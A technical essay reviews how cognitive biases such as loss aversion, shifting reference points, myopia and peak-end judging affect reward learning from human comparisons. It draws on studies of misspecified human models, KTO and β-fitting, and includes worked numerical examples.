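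The usual test can also make people appear more loss-averse than they are. Researchers often offer a list of bets with a fixed gain and a growing loss, such as an even chance of winning $100 or losing $10, $25, $50 or $100. Most of the losses are smaller than the gain, so people can appear loss-averse by turning down favourable bets, but have almost no chance to appear the opposite. Zeif and Yechiam calculate that someone who answered this list at random would appear to have a λ of 3.47.

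They tested the effect of the list on about 2,400 people online. When they used an earlier study's list, with a gain of $6 and losses from $2 to $7, 23% of people accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6. When the losses ran from $4 to $8 in random order, 51% accepted the same bet. The table shows how often people accepted even bets of different sizes in this more balanced design, and the average λ where the bets allowed an estimate.

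| Amount won or lost | Accepted the bet | Average λ |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | 51% | 0.92 |
| $6, with real money | 69% | 0.64 |
| $10 | 64% | – |
| $20 | 50% | – |
| $40 | 35% | 1.16 |
| $100 | 34% | 1.64 |

Loss aversion appeared only for the larger amounts, which is a problem for a theory in which λ is the same for all amounts. The real-money result is less convincing than it looks because the participants had just received $8 to play with, so losing $6 of it may have felt like a smaller gain rather than a loss.

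Loss aversion also varies widely between people. *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,000 people in representative American samples, using choices with real consequences. About half were *loss-tolerant*, meaning they accepted gambles with a possible loss and a negative average payoff. Earlier studies, mostly of students, had suggested that 70% to 90% of people are loss-averse. These attitudes were fairly stable over time, and loss-tolerant people were more likely to report recent gambling.

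The samples alone don't explain the disagreement, because Brown and colleagues found higher estimates in studies of the general population than in studies of students. Together, all the study features they recorded accounted for only 14.4% of the variation between estimates. Loss aversion is probably real for substantial stakes, but no standard λ is safe to build into a preference model. None of these estimates comes from people judging someone else's behaviour.

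### Gains and losses compared with what?

To apply the value function to a clip, we need to know what the judge treats as zero. Take segments A (2, 2, 2, 2) and B (0, 6, −2, 3) again, with λ = 2 and α = 1. If the judge compares each step with 0, the −2 for the flowerpot counts double and B's score falls from 7 to 5. With β = 1, she then prefers A 95% of the time instead of 73%. If she judges each clip as a whole, B's total of 7 is a gain, so loss aversion has no effect.

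The table adds some other possible reference points.

| What the judge compares | A | B | Prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step with 0 | 8 | 5 | 95% |
| Each step with 2 | 0 | −7 | 99.9% |
| Whole clip with 0 | 8 | 7 | 73% |
| Whole clip with 8 | 0 | −2 | 88% |
| Whole clip with 10 | −4 | −6 | 88% |

In the last row, both clips are losses, so λ just doubles the difference between them. If all her comparisons were of this kind, this judge would be indistinguishable from an unbiased one with β = 2.

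The reference point for each step also depends on what counts as a step. If the learner records behaviour at longer intervals and merges B's last two steps into one, their combined reward is +1, so the loss disappears.

In *Searching for the reference point*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020) compared six possible rules for which reference points people use for gambles. They ran an experiment in Moldova with stakes of up to a week's salary. The most common reference points were the status quo and a *security level*, the highest amount a person can be sure of getting by choosing well. They found little support for the idea that people compare outcomes with what they expected.

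Both rules are hard to interpret for an onlooker with nothing at stake. Her status quo might be the scene at the start of the clip, or a robot that does nothing. The security level is the best of the options' worst outcomes. If she applies it to steps, the worst step is 2 in A and −2 in B, so the reference point is 2, as in the second row of the table. If she applies it to whole clips, each clip has only one total, so the reference point is the higher total, 8.

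Most researchers who estimate λ don't test the reference point. Three-quarters of the estimates that Brown and colleagues collected were calculated by assuming that it is zero. This assumption is riskier in reward learning, where the zero point of the rewards is unknown. If a loss-averse judge compares each step with 0, adding 2 to every step reward turns the flowerpot from a loss into a neutral event. A learner that includes loss aversion therefore has to find the reference point too, because it will learn the wrong rewards if it assumes the wrong one.

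Differences between judges can also hide the bias. Suppose all judges consider each step separately, half with λ = 2 and half with λ = 0.5. The second group scores B at 0 + 6 − 1 + 3 = 8, the same as A, so it chooses A half the time. Together, the two groups choose A in 73% of comparisons, the same rate as unbiased judges.

### Judging a robot by its possible outcomes

Probability weighting matters when people compare actions with uncertain results. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, combined 812 estimates of prospect theory's other parameters from 166 papers. Sensitivity to probability averaged 0.68, where 1 would mean no distortion. They calculate that almost every future study should find a value below 1, but that the amount of distortion will vary a lot. The method researchers used to ask about risk predicted the estimates best, although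 the theory implies that the method shouldn't matter.

Imai and colleagues suspect that much of the pattern comes from difficulty processing the problem, not from attitudes to risk. They cite an experiment in which people showed a similar pattern when the choices were equally complicated but involved no risk. In another, the pattern disappeared when people who had read a gamble's odds also saw sample outcomes. They also note that in many studies, people who have to discover the odds by sampling show the opposite distortion and give rare events too little weight. Someone who watches a robot repeat an action learns the odds in much the same way, so she may well give too little weight to a rare collision.

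But suppose the judge does follow prospect theory. A robot can wait and get 0, or take a short cut with a 99% chance of gaining 1 and a 1% chance of a collision and losing 20. The short cut is worth 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79 on average, so an unbiased judge with β = 1 prefers it 69% of the time. A judge with the same β but with λ = 2 and α = 1, who weights probabilities with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, values the short cut at 0.94 − 2 × 0.057 × 20 = −1.33 and prefers it only 21% of the time.

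A learner that knows the short cut saves 1 but assumes the judge is unbiased will infer that a collision has a reward of −232, since 0.99 − 0.01 × 232 = −1.33. Its predictions will then be wrong when the odds change. At a 10% chance of collision, the judge values the short cut at about −6, but the learner will predict −22.

In July 2026, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, tested whether a learner could avoid this mistake by fitting cumulative prospect theory. In their simulation, a robot moves among pedestrians in corridors, doorways and open spaces. It has seven possible actions, such as slowing down or turning left. For each action in each scene, they ran the simulation 50 times and recorded five features of the result:

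| Feature | True reward weight |
|---|---|
| Distance kept from pedestrians | 0.10 |
| How far pedestrians had to deviate | −0.20 |
| Progress towards the goal | 0.30 |
| Smoothness of the path | 0.05 |
| Number of collisions | −0.25 |

Tung and colleagues simulated three judges. The first compared actions by their average reward. The second followed prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameter values, and the third had stronger biases (α = 0.80, λ = 3, γ = 0.50). One learner assumed that judges compare actions by average reward, while the other estimated the reward weights and the prospect theory parameters together. The researchers ran each combination of judge and learner five times and tested the learners on new scenes by comparing each learner's choice of action with the judge's.

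Each learner did best with the kind of judge it assumed. With the two biased judges, the prospect-theory learner kept improving as it received more comparisons, while the other learner levelled off at a higher regret. With the unbiased judge, the prospect-theory learner's extra parameters made it learn less efficiently.

The experiment shows that the right model helps when a judge follows prospect theory exactly. It does not show that people judge robots this way, and Tung and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. They also measured the quality of the chosen actions, not how close the learned weights came to the true ones, so a learner could score well by copying the judge's caution without working out how much of it was bias.

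Fifty runs are also rather few for studying rare events. A collision with a 1% chance would be missing from 61% of such samples, and in the rest it would look at least twice as likely as it is. A real judge would also need some way to take in all 50 outcomes. If she watched them one by one, she might underweight the collisions rather than overweight them, as the model predicts.

### KTO

Prospect theory has had more influence on the training of language models, through a method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed KTO to learn from single answers that people have marked as good or bad, so it doesn't need comparisons between answers. It adjusts the language model directly, without first fitting a separate reward function.

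KTO gives each answer an implied reward r, the logarithm of how many times likelier the model is to give that answer now than it was before this training. Training then tries to maximise the following value:

value of a good answer = λ_D σ(β(r − z₀))

value of a bad answer = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r))

Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), the S-shaped curve of the Boltzmann model. The reference point z₀ is the average implied reward of the model's own answers, which KTO estimates roughly by pairing questions with answers to other questions. In this formula, β sets how quickly the value levels off, and is not a judge's rationality parameter. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable answers count.

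KTO borrows three things from prospect theory: a reference point, a value function that levels off for large gains and large losses, and the option to weight losses and gains differently. It replaces the power function x^α, which makes training unstable, with the logistic function σ. It leaves out probability weighting because a person who reads one answer doesn't see the probabilities of all the answers the model might have given. Both weights are 1 by default, so KTO doesn't assume loss aversion.

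Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving good answers a total weight between 1 and 1.5 times that of bad ones. If there are ten bad examples for every good one, each good example should count 10 to 15 times as much as each bad one. This is the opposite of loss aversion, although they suggest giving bad answers more weight when avoiding harm is the priority, as in training a model not to produce toxic text.

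They compared several versions by training the same 7-billion-parameter model and testing it on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and a set of hard reasoning tasks (BBH). Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a widely used method that trains a model directly on comparisons.

| Training method | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| KTO, equal weights | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, bad answers count twice | 47.0 | 30.5 |
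| KTO, good answers count twice | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |

The reference point and the levelling off seem to help, but adding loss aversion made the model worse. These results are about what makes training work, and they aren't evidence of whether the people who marked the answers were loss-averse.

KTO also doesn't correct for a biased judge. Suppose an annotator rejects a useful answer because one small slip bothers her more than it should. Training with KTO then makes the answer less likely, and a higher λ_U would lower its probability even further. To correct the bias, a learner would have to estimate how much she exaggerates losses and remove that from the reward. KTO gives little weight to examples that conflict strongly with what the model has learned so far. This protects against occasional wrong labels, but not against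 a bias that runs through most of them, because the model will learn to fit those labels.

Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, adapt the idea to segments of robot behaviour that people have marked as safe or unsafe. A segment's score depends on how much more likely the trained robot is than a reference robot to take the actions in that segment. The reference point is the average score of the segments in the data. Safe and unsafe segments have separate weights. The designer chooses the balance between them and adjusts it for the number of segments of each kind, so the weights aren't estimates of anyone's loss aversion.

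### When caution is optimal

Behaviour that looks loss-averse can also come from optimal planning. In *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, Chen (2026) studied simulated agents that maximise their expected reward and have none of the biases in prospect theory. Each agent holds some amount of a resource and fails permanently if it runs out.

In one example, a safe action adds 1 unit. A risky one adds 24 with probability 0.65 and loses 30 otherwise, so it gains 5.1 on average. The reward is the change in the resource, and the discount factor is 0.95. The best policy is to take the risk only when the agent has more than 30 units. With 30 or fewer, a single loss would end the game, and the agent would lose everything it could have earned later.

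The pattern reverses when things are getting worse. In another example, the safe action loses 16 units, and the risky one gains 30 with probability 0.4 and loses 50 otherwise, for an average loss of 18. An agent with 16 units or fewer should gamble, because the safe action would certainly leave it with nothing, while a win would let it survive longer. Prospect theory also predicts caution about gains and risk-taking about losses, but explains both by the shape of the value function.

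Chen also compares how much the agent's state value falls after a loss with how much it rises after a win. Suppose wins and losses are the same size. Far from failure, the state value is slightly below what it would be if failure were impossible. A win multiplies this shortfall by some factor z below 1, and a loss divides it by z. The ratio of the fall to the rise is therefore:

(1/z − 1) / (1 − z) = 1/z

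If the agent wins 65% of the time, the ratio is 2.14, close to Tversky and Kahneman's λ of 2.25. The ratio falls to 1.55 at a 55% win rate and rises to 4.34 at 80%. Simulations of 343 growing environments, including some with unequal wins and losses, matched the general formula almost exactly.

The resemblance to 2.25 is less meaningful than it looks, because when the agent is far from failure, both the fall and the rise are tiny compared with the immediate reward, so it takes the gamble anyway. Chen warns that the ratio is not an estimate of the psychological λ and does not claim that the model explains why people are loss-averse. The agent's caution near failure matters more for reward learning, because a good judge and a biased one may give the same verdict there.

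Suppose a judge sees a robot with 25 units left choose between the safe and risky actions in the first example, and correctly prefers the safe one. A learner that considers only the immediate rewards could explain her preference by loss aversion with any λ above 1.39, since the gamble is then worth less than 1. If the learner corrected for this supposed bias, the robot would gamble, with a 35% chance of failing permanently.

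Showing her the same choice when the robot has 300 units would help. A judge who plans well would now accept the gamble. A judge who considers only the immediate gains and losses, with λ = 2, would still value it at 15.6 − 21 = −5.4 and refuse. The test works only if the judge can see how close the robot is to failing, which a short clip may not show.

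## What a wrong model of the judge does to the learned reward

A learner has the wrong model of a judge if it mistakes her good planning for loss aversion, or if it overlooks a bias she has. No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters how much a *misspecification*, a mismatch between the assumed model and the real person, distorts the learned reward. Most research on this question concerns actors rather than judges, and simulated people rather than real ones.

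Good predictions don't guarantee a correct reward. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans point out that machine learning matches observed data well but infers unobserved quantities less reliably, and that very different accounts of a person's goals and beliefs can predict similar behaviour. For example, a learner whose model leaves out the fact that judges count the last step three times can predict their choices between A and B perfectly and still learn the wrong reward.

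Mistakes unrelated to the judges' biases can also distort the learned reward. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), the judges follow the standard preference model, but the learner can't fully observe the environment and has an inexact model of how it changes, so it makes errors about which states a clip passed through. These errors add a term to the upper bound on the reward error, beyond the usual one for limited data.

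### How bad it can get

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how wrong the learned reward can be when the model of the person is nearly right. They study people who act rather than judge. The reward function has unknown parameters θ, such as the position of a landing pad. The person takes action a in state s with probability π*(a | s; θ), but the learner assumes this probability is π̃(a | s; θ). The learner then chooses the parameters θ̃ that make the observed actions most likely under π̃.

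They measure the model's error by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL = Σ π*(a) log [π*(a) / π̃(a)]

This is the average extra cross-entropy loss from predicting with the model instead of the true probabilities. It is zero only if the two agree.

Their negative result covers any task with continuous actions, any assumed model, any set of observed actions and any ε above zero, however small. There is always some possible person whose KL divergence from the model is below ε in every state and for every reward function, and for whom each observed action is the most likely one, but whose true parameters θ* satisfy:

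‖θ̃ − θ*‖² > ½ × the largest squared distance between any two candidates for θ

In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. She wants a low number if θ is near 0 and a high one if it is near 1. She follows the learner's model with one exception. When her θ is below 0.001, she is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval next to 1. If she does, the learner infers that θ is close to 1, when it is really close to 0. If the interval is a trillionth wide, she picks a number in it less than one time in a thousand, so the KL divergence between her behaviour and the model is only about 0.01.

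The general proof uses a narrow spike of this kind around every observed action. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's bias would have to occur exactly at the observed actions. Those actions would also be unrepresentative, since she would rarely choose the numbers right beside them.

Such spikes can't occur when a judge chooses between two clips. If the KL divergence is below 0.01, her probability of choosing a clip is within about 7 percentage points of the model's. But when she almost always chooses the same clip, a small difference in probability can still mean a large difference in reward. Suppose a reward gap of 9.2 should lead her to choose the better clip 99.99% of the time, but occasional slips reduce this to 99.9%. The KL divergence is only about 0.001, but the learner infers a gap of 6.9.

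### When the error stays in proportion

The positive result needs an extra condition, *strong log-concavity*. For some constant c above zero, every action and state, and any two parameter values θ and θ′, both the true and the assumed probabilities must satisfy:

log π(a | s; θ′) ≤ log π(a | s; θ) + slope × (θ′ − θ) − (c/2) ‖θ′ − θ‖²

Here the slope is that of log π at θ. As a function of θ, the logarithm must therefore bend downwards at least as sharply as a parabola. Hong and colleagues also assume that the correct model would recover θ* from the data, which sets aside sampling error and ambiguity. Then:

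average ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL

The average on the right covers the states the person visits and uses only her true reward function. The bound is on the squared error, so halving the largest possible error requires cutting the model's KL divergence to a quarter.

With plenty of data, the loss at the true parameters is exactly the KL divergence above the lowest loss that any predictions could achieve, so it is at most that far above the loss at the fitted parameters. Log-concavity makes the loss rise by at least (c/2) times the squared distance from the fitted parameters, so the true parameters can't be far from the fitted ones.

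The same argument applies to a judge. Suppose the only unknown is the gap between the sums of A and B. With β = 1, c is the lowest value of P(1 − P) over the possible gaps, where P is the probability of choosing A. The true gap is 1, but judges who count the last step three times choose as if it were −1. The KL divergence is 0.46, and c is 0.197 for gaps between −1 and 1, so the squared error is at most 4.7. The actual squared error is 2² = 4. If gaps of up to 5 in either direction are possible, c drops to 0.0066 and the limit rises to 139, because it is hard to infer the size of a gap from lopsided choices.

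Log-concavity rules out an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter rises and then becomes attractive again. The spikes in the negative result violate this condition, but so do some ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues give a small grid in which moving up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

For myopia, they limit the KL divergence in terms of discount factors. Suppose the person plans with a factor γ*, the learner assumes γ̃, there are |A| possible actions, and no reward is larger than R in either direction. Then:

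average KL ≤ 2 |A| R |γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)]

So if log-concavity holds, the reward error shrinks to zero as the learner's discount factor approaches the person's. But the formula is a weak guarantee in practice. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.9, it allows a KL divergence of 320, while a divergence of 0.46 was enough to reverse the order of A and B.

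The experimental results look better than the guarantee. In three small grids, a simulated person could walk to a distant goal with a reward of 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint with a reward of 1, and the learner had to infer the goal's reward. A more myopic person favoured the waypoint more. The error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the KL divergence, without sudden jumps. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern when the simulated person underestimated her chance of slipping. They also found it in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, with simulated players who misjudged the physics or were still learning to play.

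*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) is a theoretical study of inferring rewards from people who are still learning. If an observer knows only that a person's average regret is falling towards zero, it generally can't recover their whole reward function, because the person may never show how they rank the poorer options. If the person follows the Boltzmann model, the observer can bound the error in the reward it infers, and the bound depends on how often the person visits each state.

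Hong and colleagues also recorded 10 real people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching a pad off to one side. The learner then inferred the pad's position using a series of models that mixed near-optimal play with the imitation. The larger the share of imitation, the closer the learner's estimate came to the true position. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy, since each model was a step directly towards the right one and the learner had only one number to infer. A more realistic improvement to the model might correct one bias and leave in place another that had been cancelling it.

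### Which mismatches are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove exactly which departures from a standard model do no harm. Their results are purely theoretical, concern actors, and assume unlimited data. How much the Boltzmann model tolerates depends on what the learned reward is for:

| What the learned reward must get right | What the person may do |
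|---|---|
| The best action in every state | Anything, as long as she takes the best actions most often in every state and never rules out any action |
| The ranking of all ways of behaving | Only follow the Boltzmann model with a different β |

The first row allows mistakes of any size and pattern, as long as the best action is always the person's most frequent one. Knox and colleagues' theorem about regret judges has a similar condition, since it requires only that they choose the clip with less regret more than half the time. But a myopic person who usually stops at the waypoint doesn't meet this kind of condition, and neither does the judge who usually prefers B. A learner that assumes the person always acts optimally tolerates no mistakes.

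These are all-or-nothing results, so Skalse and Abate also ask whether a small mismatch leads to only a small error. They measure the error on a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects how badly a robot could do by following the learned reward instead of the true one. If the learner's discount factor differs even slightly from the person's, the error is about 0.5 or more for some reward functions, which Skalse and Abate regard as very large.

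Suppose, for example, that a person's reward is 980 for entering a shed, −20 for each further step inside and −1,000 for leaving, and that she discounts by 0.98 per step. If she enters and stays forever, her total is 980 − 20 × 0.98/0.02 = 0. If she leaves at the next step, it is 980 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 0. Every visit is worth 0 to her, so she neither seeks out the shed nor avoids it. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 concludes that the shed is neutral. But at 0.99, staying forever is worth 980 − 20 × 0.99/0.01 = −1,000. If the two discount factors were closer together, larger rewards would produce the same loss.

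A judge who compared short clips by their summed rewards would expose this mistake, because she would strongly prefer a clip that ended just after the robot entered the shed. If she instead compared clips by regret, and also discounted by 0.98, her choices would not expose it, because she would see no loss in entering the shed.

Hong and colleagues avoid such cases by assuming that only one reward function fits the data best. In their experiments the learner had to infer only a single number, so it could not arrive at rewards that cancel out. Skalse and Abate object that the assumption rarely holds in practice, and that two reward functions with similar parameters can produce very different behaviour. Both sets of theorems can be true, because the optimistic set applies when a designer has already narrowed the reward down to a few quantities, while a neural network that assigns a reward to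 every state and action is closer to the pessimistic case. But the pessimistic theorem is about the worst reward functions, not how common they are.

Skalse and Abate reach a similar conclusion about small errors of any kind in the person's behaviour. If she values one option 0.001 more than another, she chooses it 50.025% of the time at β = 1, and if she values it 0.001 less, she chooses it 49.975% of the time. A tiny error in her behaviour is enough to make the learner confuse these two preferences. This problem arises only for rewards very close to zero, so they suggest that assuming a minimum size for the rewards could avoid it.

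### The optimist near a hole

If the learner knows about a bias, the bias can reveal more about what a person wants. Chan and colleagues measure how informative behaviour is by the *mutual information*:

information = H(θ) − H(θ | behaviour)

H is the entropy, which here measures uncertainty about the reward. A rational person may behave the same way under many reward functions, so we can't tell from her behaviour which of them she has, while a person with a bias may behave differently under each.

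The example takes place on an icy grid. A step goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. Falling into a hole carries a penalty of 10. The grid has an upper and a lower reward, and either the upper is worth 4 and the lower 1, or the reverse. An optimist multiplies the true probability of each outcome by exp(3.16 × its value), then rescales the results to add up to 1. In certain cells near the hole, a rational person moves away from it in both cases, but the optimist heads for the larger reward.

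To see why the two people differ, suppose the hole is to the right, the rewards are directly above and below, and the upper one is worth 4. Suppose also that the cell on the left is worth 3.8 because it leads safely to the larger reward.

| Step | True expected value | Optimist's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.8 × 4 + 0.1 × 3.8 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.58 | 3.99 |
| Left | 0.8 × 3.8 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.54 | 3.84 |

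The optimist treats the hole as practically impossible and steps up. If the lower reward were 4, she would step down. A learner that knows how optimistic she is can tell from a single step which reward is larger. The rational person steps left either way, so the learner has to see where she goes next.

A learner that assumed the optimist was rational would misjudge the rewards badly. If the safe cell is always worth 95% of the upper reward, a rational person would step up only if the upper reward were more than 31.

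Chan and colleagues found the same effect with simulated drivers, who had one of four reward functions. The learner's log loss was log 4 = 1.386 before it saw any driving, and 1.383 after it watched drivers who planned seven steps ahead. It learned almost nothing because these drivers merged between two cars whatever their preferences. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and watching them reduced the loss to 0.69, equivalent to narrowing four candidates to two. In random test environments, every bias Chan and colleagues tried, except a version of prospect theory, was at some strength more informative than rational behaviour.

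All these people were simulated actors, but a judge's bias can also be informative. Suppose one clip shows step x and then step y, and another shows them in the opposite order. A judge who adds up the rewards is indifferent between the clips, whatever x and y are worth. But if she counts the last step three times, she prefers the clip that ends with the better step, so a learner that correctly models her bias can infer which step is better. Random errors can be informative too. Chan and colleagues prove that Boltzmann behaviour can reveal everything about the reward in cases where perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing.

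The advantage depends on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues' learner assumed that biased people followed the Boltzmann model with β = 10, its estimates were often worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. In many cases it did better when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. Even confusing steep discounting with a short planning horizon was better than assuming no bias. However, the log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, and a learner that assumes a β of 10 will be very confident.

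### Can β absorb the bias?

A lower β makes the learner less confident. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether lowering β could make up for a bias that the learner doesn't model. They first told a simulated person which reward function to pursue, and chose the β that made her behaviour most likely. They then used this β to infer other reward functions from her behaviour.

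The people in their main test were actors, who moved around a grid of coloured squares. Fitting β gave better results than setting it to 1 when people were myopic or when they pursued the highest single reward instead of the sum. It made no difference when they were optimists. In another test, people were both myopic and drawn to extremes. On a scale where 0 means the robot did as well as with the true reward and 1 means it did no better than chance, the average score was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with the correct model of the bias.

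Ghosal and colleagues tested only one bias in judges, myopia. Their simulated judges gave less weight to later rewards in a clip. Fitting β again helped substantially, but over a narrower range of discount factors, because even the correct model did poorly when the judges discounted too steeply. An optimist's false beliefs about what will happen next could affect how a judge compares two finished clips only if the judge considers what the last states will lead to, as well as the rewards in the clips.

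In the Boltzmann model, β multiplies the gap between two clips' scores, so a positive β can shrink or stretch the gap but never reverse it. A judge who discounts by 0.5 per step scores A at 3.75 and B at 2.88. Her gap is 0.87 instead of the true 1, so a learner with β = 0.87 predicts her choice between the two correctly. A judge with a two-step horizon scores A at 4 and B at 6. Her gap is −2, which no positive β can produce from a true gap of 1. The learner can do no better than set β near zero and treat her choice as a coin flip.

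A single β also has to suit all the comparisons or tasks. Ghosal and colleagues found that the best value for a myopic actor was nearly the same for every reward function, so a value fitted on one task worked on another. The best value for an optimist varied much more, and an extreme optimist's behaviour didn't resemble Boltzmann behaviour under any reward function.

A close fit doesn't guarantee accurate reward inference either. With a discount factor of 0.1, the Boltzmann model fitted the myopic actor's behaviour well and the best β hardly varied, but fitting β still did worse than using the correct model. The learner couldn't identify the true reward function because nearly all of them fitted her behaviour equally well.

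If β has to be guessed, Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing low. A judge who never errs is consistent with the true reward at any β. But if she once picks a clip whose true reward is lower by 5, the probability of that choice under the true reward is 0.7% at β = 1 and about 2 in 10²² at β = 10. With the higher β, a single mistake therefore practically rules out the true reward. In their simulations, the robot behaved about as well with too low a β as with the right one, but the learned rewards were further from the true ones.

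Seven real people then each gave 25 demonstrations with deliberately slippery controls and judged 25 pairs of routes, using reward functions the researchers gave them. Fitting β helped significantly with the demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not with the comparisons (p = 0.34), because people judged the routes almost perfectly. The screen showed how long each route spent on every colour, which made the task unusually easy. The study therefore doesn't show whether fitting β can account for a real judge's bias. Fitting β also requires people to judge by someone else's reward function, and they may do that more or less carefully than they judge by their own.

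### Turning down suspect comparisons

A single β treats all of a judge's verdicts as equally reliable. In May 2026, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, proposed lowering β only for verdicts that look biased. A language model estimates the probability D that the preferred answer reflects a cognitive bias, and the learner sets:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(d − D)))

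In their main experiment, the cut-off d was 0.4 and the steepness k was 30. A verdict with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05.

Horter and colleagues tested this on two sets of questions, one of 205 and the other of about 30,000. The questions invite well-known errors, such as relying too heavily on a first impression or putting more money into a failing project because of what has already been spent. Each question had a correct answer and a biased one. The researchers simulated all the judges, who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. They then trained a reward function on these judgements and used it to train a language model. The table shows how often the resulting model gave the correct answer on the larger set.

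| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| β = 1 for every verdict | 1.8% |
| Lower β for suspect verdicts | 67.6% |

Other fixed values of β, and values chosen at random, did as badly as β = 1. When five out of six verdicts were biased, the method still reached 53.5%. On the smaller set it reached 49.2%, compared with about 10% for a fixed β. However, the method's lead over the untrained model on this set was not significant with only 21 test questions.

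No single value of β could have made the learner rank the correct answer higher. If a quarter of the verdicts favour the correct answer, the learner fits a reward gap of log(0.25/0.75)/β = −1.10/β, which is negative for every positive β. With separate β values for correct and biased verdicts, the fitted gap is positive whenever the first is more than three times the second. At 0.95 and 0.05, the ratio is 19 and the gap is about +2.6.

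This also explains why flagging questions that tend to mislead people isn't enough. When Horter and colleagues based β on the question alone, correct and biased verdicts on the same question got the same β, and the trained model's accuracy was 9.4%, about the same as with no correction.

A lower β therefore gives a verdict less weight against verdicts that contradict it, but doesn't make it evidence for the other answer. If every judge had chosen the answer the bias favours, the verdicts would still have counted towards that answer at any β above zero, and at zero they would have given no information about the pair. A negative β would reverse the verdict, but that makes sense only if the judge is known to reliably pick the worse option.

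Lowering β can backfire when all the verdicts on a pair look equally suspect. If three out of four verdicts favour the biased answer and each has a β of 0.05, the best-fitting gap is −1.10/0.05 = −22, so the learner would eventually exaggerate the bias. Reducing each verdict's weight in the loss instead, with β left at 1, would keep the gap at −1.10.

The method also works only as well as the detector. On the larger set, the detector gave the biased answer the higher score in 82% of pairs. For the 21 biases it recognised more than 85% of the time, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with β = 1. For the four it recognised less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues had also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the detector was systematically wrong, and reversed its scores there.

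Those examples were possible because the questions had correct answers, which many of the judgements used in RLHF lack. To decide whether a preference for segment B should get a low β, the detector would have to distinguish a judge who was misled by the strong finish from one who values strong finishes.

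## Why choices alone cannot separate bias from values

To correct a biased verdict, a learner has to know which part of it is the bias. For loss aversion, a short algebraic proof shows that the judge's choices alone can't reveal this, however many the learner observes.

### Two judges who never disagree

The loss-averse judge with λ = 2 compares each step with 0. She counts the flowerpot's penalty of 2 as 4, so she scores segment B at 5 instead of 7. An unbiased judge who thinks the penalty should be 4 also scores B at 5. Both judges score segment A at 8, so they are equally likely to choose A over B.

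The same thing happens with every pair of clips. Let r be the loss-averse judge's reward function, and define another one, r′:

r′(step) = r(step) if r(step) is zero or more

r′(step) = λ r(step) if r(step) is negative

The loss-averse judge scores a clip by adding up r′ over its steps, as an unbiased judge with the reward function r′ would. The two judges therefore give every clip the same score and have the same choice probabilities in every comparison. They are equally likely to produce any given set of verdicts, however large.

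We can infer only the product of λ and the penalty from the verdicts. A product of 4 could mean a penalty of 2 and λ = 2, a penalty of 4 and no bias, or a penalty of 8 from a loss-tolerant judge with λ = 0.5. The right action depends on which explanation is true. If a robot can save 3 by breaking a flowerpot, it should do so when the true penalty is 2 but not when it is 4.

The proof applies to any distortion that affects one step at a time. A judge who notices only half the harm in quiet mistakes gives the same verdicts as one who thinks quiet mistakes are half as bad. The proof doesn't cover a judge whose reference point moves, because her verdicts would change with her expectations and the unbiased judge's would not. Even then, researchers would have to decide whether her disappointment at an unexpected breakage was an error or a harm worth avoiding.

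### Biases that leave a trace

Other biases show up in the data because they break *additivity*. If a judge adds up step rewards, any step that appears in both clips cancels out, so changing it in the same way in both can't affect her choice. Suppose two clips have step rewards (4, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 1). Replacing the middle step of both with a step worth 6 gives a second pair, (4, 6, 1) and (2, 6, 1). The table shows how often each judge prefers the clip that starts with 4 in each pair, with β = 1.

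| Judge | (4, 1, 1) against (2, 1, 1) | (4, 6, 1) against (2, 6, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up the rewards | 88% | 88% |
| Follows the peak-end rule | 73% | 50% |

The peak-end judge scores the clips in the first pair 2.5 and 1.5. In the second pair, both clips have a peak of 6 and an end of 1, so she is indifferent and chooses each half the time. No reward function that gives each step its own number can produce choice rates of both 73% and 50%. Enough comparisons of this kind would therefore reveal that the learner's model was wrong.

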